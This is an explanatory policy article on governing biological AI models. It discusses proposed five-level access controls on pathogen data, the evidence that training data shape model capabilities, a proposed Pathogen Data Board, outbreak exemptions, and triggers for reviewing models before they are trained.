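Peppin and colleagues place the risk in the future rather than dismissing it, and they want more attention on models built for biology. Their argument is therefore stronger against restricting models than against testing them, since testing would produce better evidence. But they also warn governments against requiring assessments that lack rigour, and this applies to unvalidated proxy tests. A government could pay for tests and publish their accuracy before attaching restrictions to the results, but any dangerous model released in the meantime would stay public. In Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), Jassi Pannu argues for acting earlier because people have repeatedly failed to predict what AI will be able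 to do.

### Five levels for pathogen data

The critics are calm partly because biological models lack data on harmful organisms. Such data are expensive to produce and often private, and data controls would be meant to keep them scarce. Bloomfield and colleagues proposed five Biosecurity Data Levels in February 2026, and a related article in *Science*, *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), presented the idea to a wider scientific audience.

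The levels depend on what an AI system could learn from the data.

| Level | What the data could teach an AI system | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not covered below, which includes the vast majority of biological data | Open, with optional monitoring |
| 1 | General patterns in the genomes and proteins of viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes | Managed access, with logs and limits on bulk downloads |
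| 2 | For virus families that could cause pandemics in animals: traits such as host range, stability and ability to escape detection | Proof of identity, security keys and hidden marks for tracing leaks |
| 3 | For virus families likely to infect people: transmissibility, virulence, and resistance to immunity or treatments | Approval of the intended use, and work inside a trusted research environment |
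| 4 | For virus families likely to cause human pandemics: what makes a variant more transmissible, more virulent or better at evading immunity than known natural strains | Screening in advance, and the same environment with closer monitoring |

Some of the security tools are not ready. For example, watermarks are hard to preserve once somebody edits the data, and a system for spotting unusual behaviour needs a good record of normal use.

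Axios reports that more than 100 researchers endorsed the framework. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, the researchers endorsed data controls in general, at a meeting held 50 years after the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA. The five levels are a smaller group's attempt to work out the details, so the endorsement doesn't show that the researchers agree on where to set them.

### Where the evidence is strongest and weakest

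Evo 2 did poorly on the viruses missing from its training data, and two other findings support the claim that data shape what a model can do. The protein model ESM3 did worse on virus-related tests when its developers left viral proteins out of its training data. When some of the researchers who proposed the data levels fine-tuned Evo 2 on human viruses, it became better at predicting viral sequences it had not seen and at predicting which SARS-CoV-2 variants evade immunity.

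All three results concern the effect of sequences and similar basic data, which belong mostly at level 1. The strictest controls, at levels 3 and 4, apply to measurements of what viral variants do. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that such measurements matter most because a virus's behaviour is hard to predict from its genome alone.

The mismatch is worse because the controls would cover only newly created data. Public databases already hold huge numbers of viral sequences, so restricting new ones at level 1 would probably change little unless they came from an unfamiliar virus. Controls could achieve the most at levels 3 and 4, where data are scarcer and fewer laboratories can produce them, but those levels also have the least evidence that the data make models more dangerous. The case for controls there currently rests mainly on biological reasoning. Researchers could test it by training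 otherwise identical models with and without a data set and comparing them on proxy tasks.

### Biosafety levels and agent lists

The names are modeled on the biosafety levels used in laboratories. A biosafety level sets precautions meant to keep an organism from infecting workers or escaping, while a data level reflects what a model could learn from the results. Laboratories handle Ebola virus at biosafety level 4, but data on the virulence of its natural strains would probably belong at data level 3. Many laboratories study seasonal influenza at biosafety level 2, but their data on variants that evade immunity unusually well could reach data level 4.

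The data levels cover viruses more broadly than the 2024 policy's agent lists. They sort viruses by family, so they would still cover an unlisted relative of a dangerous virus, and level 1 also includes viruses of plants and fungi. But the controlled levels cover only viruses. Data on toxins or on the bacteria that cause anthrax and plague would fall at level 0, with no restriction, although the 2024 policy covered work with those agents. This follows from putting pandemics first, but plague fits that reasoning poorly because it has caused pandemics.

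Bloomfield and colleagues criticise the older dual-use policies as vague for asking scientists what they "reasonably anticipated", but their own levels have the same fault. They define each controlled level as data "reasonably anticipated" to let an AI system learn certain things. They intend a later rulebook to replace this wording with specific virus families, types of data and quantities.

### Who would classify new data

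Congress would create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write those rules. Before collecting data, the lead researcher would choose a level, and an institutional or regional committee would check it by a guaranteed deadline. The board would review the most worrying kinds of experiment itself, and researchers could appeal to an independent body.

The design avoids several weaknesses of P3CO. The agency funding the research would not control the review, and the rules would bind private companies as well as grant holders. The guaranteed deadline and right of appeal address complaints about NIH's committees on human genetic data, which can take months to answer a request and whose decisions are hard to challenge.

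Most of this needs legislation. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that NIH could write interim rules if Congress is slow, but those rules would presumably cover only research that NIH funds. Other countries would have to adopt similar rules, because one laboratory abroad could publish the same measurements. American restrictions might also revive the export-control problems of 2012.

Outbreaks are the hardest practical case. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a post by a University of Virginia author, raises this problem. The proposed exemption for major outbreaks would start only after someone recognised the outbreak. In January 2020 scientists posted the first SARS-CoV-2 genome almost three weeks before WHO declared an international emergency. If the exemption had depended on that declaration, the genome would have spent those weeks under at least level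 1 controls. A safer rule would let scientists share data on any newly identified human virus immediately and have the board decide later whether to restrict further data.

There is also political pressure for wider access. In *Treat Biological Data as a Strategic Resource*, the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology urges Congress to create a single entry point where researchers can find high-quality biological data. The two plans could work together if the entry point applied the levels from the start.

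### Review before training

*Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* (2026), by Hanke, Rath and colleagues, proposes reviewing some models before anyone trains them. A project would need review if experts could reasonably expect the model to have a capability of concern, or if its training data included anything at levels 1 to 4. Reviewers would score risks and benefits separately, combine the scores and recommend safeguards. The risk score would rise with the data level, the range of pathogens the model covered and the openness of the planned release. As a last resort, reviewers could advise against building the model.

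Early review is easier for many biological models than for chatbots because the biological models often have a single purpose. EVEScape's developers, for instance, set out to predict viral mutations that evade immunity, so a reviewer could have identified that capability from the proposal. Early review could also lead a developer to leave out risky data, which is possible only before training. Few developers take precautions unprompted; an analysis cited by Hanke and colleagues found that fewer than 1.5% of more than 1,100 biological models had any safeguards.

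The two triggers give different answers for the university's three models.

| Model | Capability trigger | Data trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Protein shapes | Probably no | Yes, if the training data include proteins from animal or plant viruses |
| General genome model | Unclear, because users could fine-tune it | No, if the developers left out all viruses of eukaryotes, as Evo 2's did |
| Viral spread | Yes | Yes, probably at level 3 or 4 |

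Both triggers identify the model of viral spread, but the data trigger would probably get the other two wrong, sending a harmless protein model to review and letting through a genome model that users could retrain. Hanke and colleagues expect reviews to affect only a small share of models, but general protein models are often trained on broad public collections that include viral proteins. Counting only new, controlled data would exempt most of those models, along with any dangerous model trained entirely on public data.

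The capability trigger depends on people reporting projects they may not want reviewed. In a university, the lead researcher would flag the project, and might stay silent if a review could delay a grant. Hanke and colleagues acknowledge this conflict of interest and the shortage of reviewers who understand AI, biology and national security. They suggest two independent reviewers for each case and an anonymised register of decisions, which would show how often reviewers disagree. They want funders and companies to try voluntary reviews first and make them compulsory only if they prove useful. The federal policy issued seven weeks after their article requires no such review of computational work, so for now the trials depend on funders and developers.

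Starting the data trigger at level 2 would exempt most general protein models but cover the model of viral spread. The genome model would need a second review after training, because only a test of the finished model could show how much fine-tuning would add to its capabilities.
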